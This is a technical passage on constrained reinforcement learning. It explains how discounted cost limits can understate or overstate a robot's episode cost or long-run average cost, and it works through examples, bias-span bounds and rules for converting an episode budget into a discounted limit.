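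None of these comparisons holds if costs can be negative. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. If braking returns energy to the battery, a downhill step has a negative cost. Suppose the car gains one unit of charge on each of its first 100 steps and uses one on each of the next 900. It uses 800 units overall, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its discounted cost is −26.8, so it would meet even a limit of 0.

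Discounting can also overstate the total cost. If the car uses one unit on each of the first 100 steps, none on the next 800, and regains one on each of the last 100, its total cost is 0 but its discounted cost is 63.4, so a discounted limit of 25 would reject it. Adding 1 to the cost of every step makes all the costs non-negative but doesn't fix the problem, because it adds 1,000 to the total and only about 100 to the discounted cost.

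### When discounting gives the right total

In some processes the discounted cost is exactly the total the designer wants, and this is the strongest argument in its favour. Suppose that after every step the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the robot has done. Let $N$ be the number of steps it lasts. Step $t$ takes place only if the process has survived $t$ chances of ending, which has probability $\gamma^t$. The expected total, without any discounting, is then

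$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr(N > t)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] = J_\gamma(\pi).$$

Shwartz, in *Death and Discounting*, treats the discount factor as a model of how long a process lasts. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it lasts 100 steps on average. Dewanto and Gallagher's examples of what can end a process include somebody shutting down a robot and an engine failing because of the weather.

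In a process like this, 0.65 is the correct expected number of hazard steps for the robot with a dangerous second half. Only about one run in 152 reaches step 500, and those that do average about 99 hazard steps before ending or reaching step 1,000. The undiscounted count of 500 would greatly overstate the expected harm. The designer would also be right to care less about late hazards, since most runs end before reaching them.

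Discounting is also justified when the costs are money, because money set aside now earns interest. A discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to an interest rate of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ per step, or about 1.01% at $\gamma = 0.99$. At that rate, an operator who expects a repair bill of \$100 in 69 steps can cover it by setting aside \$50 now. If the limit applies to the present value of all future repair bills, later bills should count for less.

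The argument from random stopping also applies when the chance of ending varies from step to step. *Markov Decision Processes on Borel Spaces with Total Cost and Random Horizon* (Cruz-Suárez, Ilhuicatzi-Roldán and Montes-de-Oca, 2013) notes that the expected total cost over a random number of steps is the same as a discounted cost whose factor changes over time. The weight on each step is the probability that the process reaches it. Discounting by a constant factor is therefore correct when the chance of ending is the same at every step.

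### A robot that keeps running

The robot in the running example always completes its 1,000 steps, so it reaches every step with probability 1. By the same argument used to defend discounting, every step should then have a weight of 1, and the expected total is the undiscounted episode cost.

A discounted limit of 25 applies to the average total cost of an imaginary robot that has a 1% chance of stopping after every step. If the imaginary robot and the real one are both in a hazard with probability 0.25 at each step, the imaginary robot averages 25 hazard steps per run and the real one averages 250. The imaginary robot completes a full episode about once in 23,000 attempts. The worst-case ratio is also about 23,000, because the discount weight on the last step equals the imaginary robot's probability of reaching it.

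Wachi and colleagues define the usual safety constraint as a discounted sum of costs over a fixed number of steps. This sum gives the expected total cost of a process that stops at random or after that number of steps, whichever comes first. Discounting is therefore easier to defend if real episodes can end at random before the maximum length, but this justification does not apply if nothing stops the robot before then.

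The argument from interest rates also depends on the length of a step. A rate of 1% per step might be reasonable if a step is a month, but if the robot takes ten steps a second, the same rate implies that a dollar in seven seconds' time is worth 50 cents today. Many costs also have no price. Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Constrained total undiscounted continuous-time Markov decision processes*, mention the total time for which a disease remains endemic, and see no obvious monetary reason to discount it. The charge in the electric car's battery is another example, since a unit of energy used in the last kilometre drains it as much as one used in the first.

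Even when a robot's run can end early, the chance of stopping may depend on what the robot does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant $\gamma$ may then be inaccurate. Safety problems are especially likely to have this feature, because accidents stop robots. Suppose only hazard steps can disable the robot, each with a 1% chance. A robot always in a hazard lasts 100 steps on average, as a discount factor of 0.99 implies. A robot in a hazard on one step in forty has about a 78% chance of completing the episode, but the same discount factor implies a 0.004% chance. Discounting would therefore leave out most of the second robot's later hazards, even though the robot is very likely to still be running when they occur.

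Using separate discount factors for reward and cost creates another difficulty. Wachi and colleagues' formulation gives the safety cost its own discount factor, so a designer might choose 0.99 for the reward and 0.999 for the cost to make the robot look further ahead for danger. But a single process can't have both a 1% and a 0.1% chance of ending after the same step. Shwartz shows that a weighted sum of costs with different discount factors generally describes a process with partial information, rather than one with several time scales. For example, a robot might be randomly assigned one of two lifespans, each with its own kind of cost, and have to act without knowing which it has.

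Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor *artificial* when it is part of the solution method and corresponds to nothing in the environment. An episode of 1,000 steps has a finite total without one, but there are other good technical reasons to discount. Discounting ensures that repeated updates of the estimated values converge, and it can make estimates less noisy, though it adds some bias. These reasons may justify discounting inside an algorithm, but not using a discounted total to measure whether the robot stays within its budget.

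### When endless cycling looks cheaper than arriving

Discounting can also change which of two policies looks less harmful. A clear example comes from planning without a separate constraint, where a robot has to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy with the lowest discounted cost may keep the robot circling forever, even though the goal is reachable.

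Their example has six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the robot starting at 0 and the goal at 5. A move from position $x$ costs $x+1$, so the five moves to the goal cost $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$. If the robot tries to move left from position 0, it stays where it is and pays 1, and it can do this indefinitely. The undiscounted cost of staying is infinite, but the discounted cost is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Staying is cheaper when

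$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < 1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + 4\gamma^3 + 5\gamma^4.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying costs 10 and reaching the goal costs about 11.4, so a robot that minimises its discounted cost never sets off. The same happens for every positive discount factor below about 0.916. At 0.99, staying costs 100 and reaching the goal costs 14.6, so the robot goes to the goal.

The theorem covers deterministic problems with finitely many states, in which every step has a positive cost until the robot stops at the goal. The goal must be reachable, and there must be a cycle that avoids it. Then some choice of step costs and discount factor makes the robot cycle forever, but the theorem does not imply that any particular problem has this flaw. For instance, if every step has the same cost, a finite journey costs less than an endless one at any discount factor.

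Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the policy with the lower discounted cost can have the higher total cost if the costs per step differ enough. Suppose each step can cost anything between 0 and 1, as in Wachi and colleagues' formulation, and the robot is in a corner of the room where each step costs 0.25. To leave, it must cross 50 steps of hazard that cost 1 each, after which it incurs no further cost. Leaving has a discounted cost of $(1-0.99^{50})/0.01 \approx 39.5$, while staying forever has a discounted cost of 25, so a robot that minimises discounted cost stays. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, its total cost is 250, compared with 50 if it had left. A discounted limit of 25 would also allow the robot to stay but prohibit it from leaving.

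Suppose that in a deterministic problem of this kind, some policy can reach, in finitely many steps, a state from which it incurs no further cost. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for any discount factor close enough to 1, the policy with the lowest discounted cost also reaches such a state. The threshold depends on the problem. In the corner example the factor must exceed $0.75^{1/50}$, or about 0.9943, and a longer crossing or a less dangerous corner would require a higher one. To calculate the threshold, the designer needs to know the costs and distances, which the robot usually has to learn.

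Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully chosen discount factor might avoid the trap, but they regard this as a rule of thumb that can fail. They prefer to end the problem at the goal, so that the total is finite without discounting. They also consider minimising the average cost per step, with the robot returning to the start each time it arrives. This doesn't necessarily remove the trap, because a cycle that avoids the goal can have the lowest average cost unless arriving earns a suitable bonus.

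## Long-run average cost and when discounted cost agrees with it

For a robot that runs without end, the normalised discounted cost of any single policy approaches its average cost as the discount factor approaches 1, under mild conditions. This is the usual defence of discounting. But how close to 1 the factor must be depends on the policy, and the designer sets the factor before the optimiser finds a policy. The optimiser may therefore return a policy for which the factor is much too low.

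### How far apart the two costs are for one policy

Consider a fixed stationary policy in a unichain model, where its average cost $g$ is the same from every start. The *bias function* $h(s)$ is the expected total by which its costs from state $s$ onwards exceed or fall short of $g$ per step:

$$h(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(c_t - g)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

If the partial sums keep oscillating, as they do for a robot on a fixed circuit, $h(s)$ is their long-run average. The survey *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) illustrates this with a graph, adapted here to cost. Expected total cost, plotted against the number of steps, settles around a straight line with slope $g$, and the bias of the starting state is that line's intercept on the vertical axis.

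The bias of a state is the excess cost of the present step plus the expected bias of the next state. If $c(s)$ is the expected cost of a step from $s$ under the policy, then

$$c(s) - g = h(s) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[h(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s].$$

Adding this up over $T$ steps cancels every bias except the first and the last:

$$J_T(\pi) = Tg + h(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[h(s_T)].$$

If we multiply step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ before adding, the terms cancel only in part:

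$$J_\gamma(\pi) - \frac{g}{1-\gamma} = h(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h(s_t)].$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ add up to 1, so the right side is the bias at the start minus a weighted average of the biases at later states. Its size can't exceed the *span* of the bias, $\mathrm{sp}(h)$, which is the largest value of $h$ minus the smallest. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives

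$$\bigl|(1-\gamma)J_\gamma(\pi) - g\bigr| \le (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sp}(h).$$

Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, proves the same bound in a slightly different way and regards such identities as folklore. A fixed policy has a fixed span, so the gap vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The span depends on how fast the policy *mixes*, meaning how soon the robot's position stops depending on where it started. Boone shows that in ergodic models the span is at most the range of the costs times the longest expected journey from one state to another. A similar argument covers unichain policies with costs between 0 and 1. If $y$ is any state to which the robot keeps returning, then on the way to $y$ from another state, its costs exceed the average by at most $1-g$ per step and fall short by at most $g$ per step. The span is therefore no larger than the longest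 expected time to reach $y$.

Suppose the robot enters a hazard with probability $p$ at each step on clear floor and leaves with probability $q$ at each step in a hazard. Its average cost is $p/(p+q)$ and the span of its bias is $1/(p+q)$. The three policies below all have an average cost of 0.025. In each case, the robot starts on clear floor and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Average stay in a hazard | Average stay on clear floor | Span of the bias | Bound on the gap | Normalised discounted cost |
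|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 39 steps | 0.975 | 0.00975 | 0.0248 |
| 100 steps | 3,900 steps | 97.5 | 0.975 | 0.0126 |
| 1,000 steps | 39,000 steps | 975 | 9.75 | 0.0023 |

The discounted cost is very close to the average for the first policy. It is half the average for the second, which gets stuck for about one effective horizon at a time, and less than a tenth of the average for the third. The bound is useless for the third policy because it is at least 1, and two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than that.

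A common approximation fails in the same way. Dewanto and Gallagher trace it to David Blackwell, who in 1962 expanded the discounted value around $\gamma = 1$. The normalised discounted cost is $g + (1-\gamma)h(s_0)$ plus terms that shrink faster than $1-\gamma$, which the approximation drops. The approximation is correct to four decimal places for the first policy, but for the second it gives 0.0006 instead of 0.0126. The dropped terms are small only when the effective horizon is much longer than the policy's mixing time.

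Research on reward often avoids this problem because it compares only the best discounted value with the best average. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) uses a result of Wei and colleagues (2020) that bounds the gap between these two by $1-\gamma$ times the span of the optimal bias. If the robot can reach any state from any other under some policy, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, that span is at most the model's *diameter*, which is the longest expected journey between two states when the robot takes the fastest route. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar bound for the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities. These bounds don't carry over to a limit on cost, because the limit applies to the policy the robot actually follows, which may move slowly between states even when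 the model allows fast journeys.

### Why the gap comes from the start state

Suppose the robot's first state is random and follows the policy's *stationary distribution* $d_\pi$, which is its long-run occupancy measure added up over the actions in each state. One step of the policy leaves this distribution unchanged, so the expected cost is $g$ at the first step, the second step and every step after that. Therefore

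$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,J_\gamma(\pi \mid s_0 = s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g = g \qquad \text{for every } \gamma \text{ from 0 up to, but not including, 1}.$$

The second policy in the table makes this easy to check. Its normalised discounted cost is 0.0126 starting from clear floor and 0.5088 starting from a hazard. The policy spends 97.5% of its time on clear floor and 2.5% in hazards. Weighting the two costs by these shares gives $0.975 \times 0.0126 + 0.025 \times 0.5088$, which is 0.025.

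Discounting makes the two costs differ only if the robot's starting state is not drawn from the stationary distribution. The early steps can then have a different expected cost from later ones, and discounting gives them more weight. The derivation of the bound also shows this, because under a stationary start the expected bias is the same at the beginning as later, so the right side is zero.

An algorithm that optimises discounted value does not necessarily optimise the average. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*. The weights $d_\pi$ depend on the policy, so changing the policy changes both the discounted values and the weights on them. Standard algorithms look for the policy with the highest discounted value from each state and ignore how the policy changes the amount of time the robot spends in each state.

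### The case against discounting in endless tasks

The identity is central to *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019). The paper covers *continuing* tasks, in which the agent is never reset, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre.

They begin with the usual definition of an optimal policy, which is one that has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can represent every possible policy in a table. A neural network can represent only some policies, and usually none of these is best in every state. When two policies each have the higher value in different states, the definition provides no way to choose between them. In this sense there is no optimisation problem, because there is no single number to maximise.

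Reducing a policy's discounted values across states to a single number requires weighting the states. Naik and colleagues reject weighting by the start-state distribution, because an agent that runs forever may never see its start states again. They prefer weighting by the policy's own stationary distribution, which by the identity gives the average reward whatever the discount factor. They therefore conclude that the agent should maximise the average reward directly.

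The example has one decision. Going left earns 1 at once, and going right earns 2 after five steps. Suppose that the agent returns to the decision after five steps either way, and that the reward of 2 comes on the fifth step. Going right then averages 0.4 per step, and going left averages 0.2. But an agent that maximises discounted value goes left whenever $2\gamma^4 < 1$, that is, when the discount factor is below about 0.84.

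The first part of this argument is weak against a discounted CMDP, which comes with a start distribution. Once the designer has chosen that distribution, every policy has one discounted reward and one discounted cost, even if a neural network represents the policy. These two values determine which of two policies is better and whether each meets the limit. The objection to giving the start special treatment is harder to dismiss. Start states deserve some weight when a robot returns to a random start every 1,000 steps, because they recur. But if the robot never resets, they reflect only where it happened to begin, and a limit on discounted cost mostly constrains the harm it does soon after that.

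Researchers have since mostly agreed on the problem but disagreed about how to fix it. Dewanto and Gallagher favour maximising the average when every state recurs, but point out that the average ignores rewards earned in transient states. Discounting also works the same way for every class of model, while average-reward algorithms require the class to be known or assumed. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines the two approaches by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward and discounting only the remainder. This method needs a good estimate. In one of the paper's examples, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a true average of 2, fixing the estimate at 1 raises every value by 100.

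Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, repeat Naik and colleagues' objections and report that their average-reward method outperformed competing discounted methods in continuing tasks. They concede that discounted algorithms with a discount factor close to 1 do succeed, particularly when the best action is much better than the next best.

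### When a discount factor is close enough for reward

A classical theorem supports this concession. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it has the highest discounted reward from every state for all discount factors above some threshold below 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy, and *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes that these policies are also optimal for average reward. So without constraints, "close enough to 1" means above this threshold, where discounting gives a policy that is also optimal for average reward.

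The proof relies on an ordinary finite MDP having finitely many deterministic stationary policies. For each discount factor $\gamma$, at least one of them is optimal. The discounted reward of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. Two different functions of this kind can cross only finitely many times, so the ranking of the policies stops changing after the last crossing. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes how the range of discount factors therefore splits into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each.

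Boone uses the bias-span bound to answer a less demanding question: how large the discount factor must be for discounting to give the best average reward, whether or not a single policy stays optimal from there on. Every discounted-optimal deterministic policy also has the best average reward $g^*$ if

$$\gamma > 1 - \frac{g^* - g^\pi}{\mathrm{sp}(h^*) + \mathrm{sp}(h^\pi)}$$

for every deterministic policy $\pi$ whose average reward $g^\pi$ is lower, where $h^*$ and $h^\pi$ are the bias functions of the best policy and of $\pi$. A small difference in averages, or a large temporary gain, pushes the threshold towards 1. For instance, suppose one route earns 1 per step for ever and another earns 0.9 per step plus a single bonus of 50 at the outset. The second is worse in the long run, but it has the higher discounted reward unless $\gamma$ exceeds 0.998.

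In practice nobody knows either threshold in advance. Dewanto and Gallagher found a Blackwell threshold of about 0.83 for a small navigation task, but within a single family of tasks the threshold changed with the number of states and with a constant in the reward. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1, so the designer can't avoid the problem by choosing 0.999999. For reward, though, a correct discount factor does exist, and these difficulties are computational.

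### A robot that leaves slowly

With a constraint, there may be no correct discount factor. Suppose the robot starts on safe floor, where it earns no reward and incurs no cost. At each step it can stay or drive into a hazardous loading bay that it can never leave. Every later step in the bay brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit $d$ on the normalised discounted cost is 0.025.

If the robot leaves the safe floor with probability $p$ at each step, its discounted cost from there satisfies

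$$J_\gamma = \gamma\left(\frac{p}{1-\gamma} + (1-p)J_\gamma\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-\gamma)J_\gamma = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}.$$

Reward equals cost, so the best policy uses the whole limit. Setting the right-hand expression equal to $d$ gives

$$p = \frac{d\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,(1-d)}.$$

This is positive for every discount factor below 1, and at most 1 when $\gamma \ge d$. A robot that leaves with this probability at every step is certain to leave eventually, and is then in a hazard at every step. So the policy meets the discounted limit exactly, but its average cost is 1, forty times the limit. Raising $\gamma$ delays the departure but leaves the average cost at 1.

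| Discount factor | Average number of steps before leaving | Normalised discounted cost | Expected cost over 1,000 steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 351 | 0.025 | 669 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 3,861 | 0.025 | 119 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 38,961 | 0.025 | 12.7 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 389,961 | 0.025 | 1.3 | 1 |

At the running example's discount factor of 0.99, $p$ is about 0.00026 and the expected cost of an episode is about 119, well over the budget of 25. At a discount factor of 0.999, the robot stays within the budget for a 1,000-step episode, so a larger factor helps if somebody resets the robot in time, but not if the robot runs forever.

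This is consistent with the bias-span bound. The span for this policy is $1/p$, the expected time before leaving, which equals $39\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives a bound of $39\gamma$, which doesn't shrink as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the designer kept the policy computed at $\gamma = 0.99$ and evaluated it at 0.999, its normalised cost would be 0.206 and the violation would be obvious. But an optimiser run at 0.999 computes a new policy, which leaves a tenth as often.

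The same problem can occur when the trap has an exit. Suppose that on each step in the bay there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone rescues the robot and puts it back on safe floor. The model is then unichain, whereas a trap with no exit makes it multichain. The policy that exactly meets the discounted limit has an average cost of 0.72 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.049 at 0.9999 and 0.027 at 0.99999. In a finite unichain model the span has a largest value over all stationary policies, here 10,000, so for any chosen tolerance some discount factor brings the gap below it for all of them at once. But in this example the required effective horizon is longer than the average wait for a rescue, and the average cost stays above the limit at every discount factor below 1.

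### Why Blackwell optimality does not carry over

In the loading-bay example, the optimal $p$ keeps falling as $\gamma$ rises above 0.025, so no two discount factors above 0.025 share an optimal stationary policy. The policy that is optimal at $\gamma = 0.99$ breaks the limit at 0.999. The one that is optimal at 0.999 does meet the limit at 0.99, but it earns only a tenth of the reward that the optimal policy earns there.

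The reason is that a constrained problem may need a randomised policy, and there are infinitely many of those. An optimal policy typically has a cost exactly equal to the limit, and the amount of randomising needed to achieve this depends on the discount factor. In a finite CMDP that is feasible near $\gamma = 1$, the optimal reward is also given by a single ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$ once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, even though the optimal policy keeps changing with $\gamma$.

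If the robot could use only deterministic stationary policies, the classical reasoning would mostly still hold. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a Blackwell threshold exists for any finite set of policies in a problem with a finite horizon, and the argument about crossings also applies to costs. Once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, a deterministic policy's normalised discounted cost is on the same side of the limit as its average cost, unless the average cost is exactly at the limit, in which case the discounted cost could fall on either side. In the loading-bay example, this restriction leaves staying for ever, which is feasible, and driving straight in, which fails the discounted test for every $\gamma$ above 0.025. But the robot then loses the reward it could earn by randomising within the limit.

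A Blackwell-optimal policy must also be best from every state, but Haviv's example showed that the best constrained policy can depend on where the process starts.

The theorem can also fail without constraints, in MDPs whose transition probabilities may take the worst values from a given set. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a case where the better of two actions changes infinitely often as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

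A weaker kind of agreement does hold in constrained problems. Altman, Tidball and colleagues (2000) proved that as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the optimal values and solutions of the discounted problem converge to those of the average-cost problem, even in multichain models. In the loading-bay example, the best normalised discounted reward is 0.025 at every discount factor from 0.025 up. The best average reward is also 0.025 if the robot may randomise once, before setting off, and drive into the bay for good with probability 2.5%. The discounted occupancy measures match too, since each puts 2.5% of its weight on the bay. But the average cost of the stationary policies that are optimal for the discounted problem does not converge to the right value. It is 1 for every $\gamma$ below 1 and drops to 0 for the policy they approach, which never leaves the safe floor.

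A designer can therefore approximate the best achievable average reward by solving discounted problems, but has to check the resulting policy's average cost separately before running it.

### What the average leaves out

Average cost would have revealed the problem with the robot in the loading bay, but it doesn't reflect harm whose total is finite. Suppose a robot spends its first 500 steps in hazards while it finds its way out of a cluttered room, and never touches a hazard again. Its cost per step over $N$ steps is $500/N$, which goes to 0 as $N$ grows, so its long-run average cost is 0 and it meets any limit a designer could set. The same would be true of 500,000 hazard steps, or of a single crash with a cost of a million.

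Here the discounted cost is the better warning, because the long-run average ignores any harm that eventually stops. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the normalised discounted cost of those first 500 steps is 0.993, far above a limit of 0.025. Discounting does, however, give almost no weight to harm that comes late.

Kazemi and colleagues study a class of requirements with the same property, called *absolute liveness* specifications, such as "visit the charging station again and again". No finite stretch of behaviour can violate one, and adding such a stretch at the beginning makes no difference. They consider this a good fit for learning without resets, because early mistakes don't stop the agent from meeting the requirement later. It is a serious weakness for safety limits, because the class excludes requirements such as "never hit a person", which one bad step is enough to break.

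A standard way to account for the early steps in reward is to use a family of criteria from Arthur Veinott (1969), which Dewanto and Gallagher describe. These criteria compare policies first by average reward, then break ties by bias and, if needed, by further terms. The method doesn't transfer directly to a cost limit, because policies either meet the limit or exceed it, which leaves no ties to settle. The designer would need a second limit to cover the early harm.

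The formula for the total over $T$ steps shows how much such a limit would have to cover. With $T = 1{,}000$ and an average cost of exactly 0.025, it becomes

$$J_T(\pi) = 25 + h(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[h(s_T)].$$

The first term is the budget. The other two correct for where the robot starts and where it is likely to end up, and together they can be as large as the span of the bias. For example, the earlier policy that gets stuck in hazards for 100 steps at a time has an average cost of 0.025 whether it starts on clear floor or in a hazard, but its expected cost over an episode is about 22.6 from clear floor and about 120 from a hazard.

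The correction can also bring the total below $Tg$. In the loading-bay example at $\gamma = 0.99$, $Tg$ is 1,000, the bias at the start is −3,861 and the expected bias after 1,000 steps is about −2,980, which gives an expected total of 119. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the expected total is 12.7, so a limit on average cost would rule out a policy that stays well within the episode budget.

Per step, the correction is at most $\mathrm{sp}(h)/T$. With the running numbers, this is a thousandth of the span, while the bound on the gap between normalised discounted cost and average cost is a hundredth of the span. The average is therefore a good guide to the episode cost for a policy that mixes within a few dozen steps, but it may not be for one that takes hundreds.

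If the robot works in episodes, how the designer models the end of an episode matters even more. Designers often add a cost-free final state that the process never leaves. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that every policy then has an average reward of 0. Average cost is also 0, so a limit on it would not rule out any policy. They recommend adding a reset state instead, from which the process returns to a random start. With one cost-free reset step after each episode of 1,000 steps, the average cost is $J_T(\pi)/1{,}001$, and a budget of 25 corresponds to an average limit of $25/1{,}001 \approx 0.02498$. The early steps now count in full because they recur in every episode. For episodes of fixed length, the state has to include the number of steps taken so far, because that number determines when the process resets.

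## Turning an episode budget into a discounted limit

A designer with an episode budget of 25 must convert it before using it as the limit in an algorithm that bounds discounted cost. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the limit must be on the same scale as the algorithm's cost measure, although many safe-learning tasks state it as an undiscounted sum over an episode. Entering 25 unchanged lets a robot average 250 hazard steps.

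### Rescaling by rate

The simplest conversion assumes that the robot spends its budget evenly, at $B/T$ per step. The discounted cost of doing so is

$$d_{\text{rate}} = \frac{B}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t = \frac{B\,(1-\gamma^T)}{T\,(1-\gamma)},$$

which is about 2.5 in the running example. When $\gamma^T$ is negligible, as it is here, this is just the permitted rate of 0.025 divided by $1-\gamma$.

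If the expected cost is the same at every step, a robot meets the discounted limit exactly when it meets the budget. Otherwise the limit can be too strict or too lenient. A robot that is in a hazard for its first three steps and then safe for the rest of the episode has a discounted cost of 2.97, which exceeds the limit, although it has used only an eighth of its budget. But 500 hazard steps in the second half have a discounted cost of 0.65, which is within the limit, as are up to 633 hazard steps at the end.

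This can happen even if the robot doesn't deliberately delay harm. Suppose it always starts on clear floor, where it drives into a hazard about once every 1,940 steps, and then stays stuck for 100 steps on average. Its discounted cost is 2.5, which meets the limit, but it averages 44 hazard steps per episode. Discounting gives the most weight to the early steps, which are the safest because the robot starts on clear floor.

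The trend in expected cost per step can show which way the rule errs. Discounting gives more weight to earlier steps, so if the expected cost never rises during the episode, the discounted average is at least as high as the plain average, and any policy that meets the limit also meets the budget. If the expected cost never falls, the rule is too lenient or exact. A robot that begins in clutter and works its way out therefore meets the budget whenever it meets the limit, but one that moves into clutter later may meet the limit and still exceed the budget.

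In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) used the short form of the rule, with a rate of 0.025, to train simulated robots in Safety Gym. Their three robots entered hazards on 0.2% to 0.4% of steps, well under the permitted 2.5%. This is weak evidence for the conversion, because they limited the average discounted cost of the worst eighth of runs, which is stricter than limiting the average over all runs. The task also favoured the conversion, because a new goal appeared whenever the robot reached the old one, so the robot probably kept meeting hazards throughout the episode.

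### Tightening for the worst case

A designer who can't predict when costs will fall can assume the worst. Since the episode cost is at most $\gamma^{-(T-1)}$ times the discounted cost, the limit

$$d_{\text{worst}} = \gamma^{T-1}B$$

guarantees that the robot stays within the budget, provided costs are never negative. In the running example this limit is about 0.0011.

Almost no useful behaviour satisfies this limit. A robot with the same hazard probability at every step could average only 0.011 hazard steps per episode, or about one every 92 episodes. A robot certain to have one hazard step per episode would meet the limit only if that step fell within the last 321 steps.

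Knowing that no step costs more than 1 hardly raises the safe limit. Under that bound, the lowest discounted cost that exceeds the budget comes from a cost of 1 at each of the last 25 steps and a little more just before them. The highest safe limit is therefore the discounted cost of those 25 steps, about 0.0012.

A robot that stays within its budget can have a discounted cost of at most 22.2, which it reaches by spending its first 25 steps in hazards. Any limit between 0.0012 and 22.2 therefore allows some policies that exceed the budget and rules out others that respect it. The rate rule's limit of 2.5 is in this range, and changing it would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

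### Raising the discount factor

The range narrows as the discount factor approaches 1. The table shows how the two conversions change for a budget of 25 and an episode of 1,000 steps. The last two columns apply to the rate rule and count hazard steps that are certain to happen.

| Discount factor | Weight on the last step | Worst-case limit | Rate limit | Fewest hazard steps it can reject | Most hazard steps it can accept |
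|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.0011 | 2.5 | 3 | 633 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 16 | 42 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24 | 26 |

With a discount factor of 0.9999, the rate rule is off by at most about one step in either direction. Even the worst-case limit is usable, since a robot with a steady hazard rate could average almost 24 hazard steps under it.

Mestres and colleagues calculate how quickly their guarantee against entering an unsafe state recovers. Discounting loosens their bound on the probability from $\delta$ to $\delta\kappa$, with $\kappa$ about 2,293 in the running example, and the increase satisfies

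$$\delta(\kappa - 1) \;\le\; \frac{\delta\,(T-1)(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma^{T-1}}.$$

For a fixed episode length, the loss is therefore of order $T(1-\gamma)$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With a target of 1%, the guarantee is about 1.7% at a discount factor of 0.999 and 1.05% at 0.9999.

To restore the original guarantee, they replace the allowance of $\delta/T$ per step with

$$\frac{\delta}{T\kappa} = \frac{\delta\,\gamma^{T-1}(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

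The discounted allowances now add up to $\delta\gamma^{T-1}$, so this is the worst-case rule again, with $\delta$ in place of the budget. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, this tightens the limit only slightly. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a robot could start in an unsafe state in only about one episode in 2.3 million. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety their robots achieved in practice. A policy with an empty guarantee may therefore still be safe, but the discounted constraint gives no assurance of that, so somebody has to measure its safety separately.

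The main objection to raising the discount factor is that learning becomes harder. Suppose hazards occur independently with probability 0.025 at each step. The variance of an episode's discounted cost is then

$$0.025 \times 0.975 \times \sum_{t=0}^{999}\gamma^{2t},$$

which gives a standard deviation of 1.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 3.2 at 0.999 and 4.7 at 0.9999. Relative to the average cost, the noise actually falls, so it becomes easier to check whether the robot meets its limit. But it becomes harder to tell which actions are to blame. Detecting that one early action causes one extra hazard step takes about nine times as many episodes at 0.999 as at 0.99, and about eighteen times as many at 0.9999.

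Kim and Oh saw a related effect when they compared ways of training their value estimates. Training on the full observed sum of later costs led to more violations than relying partly on the existing estimates, which they attribute to the greater variance of the observed sums. The setting they varied, like the discount factor, determines how many noisy future steps enter each estimate.

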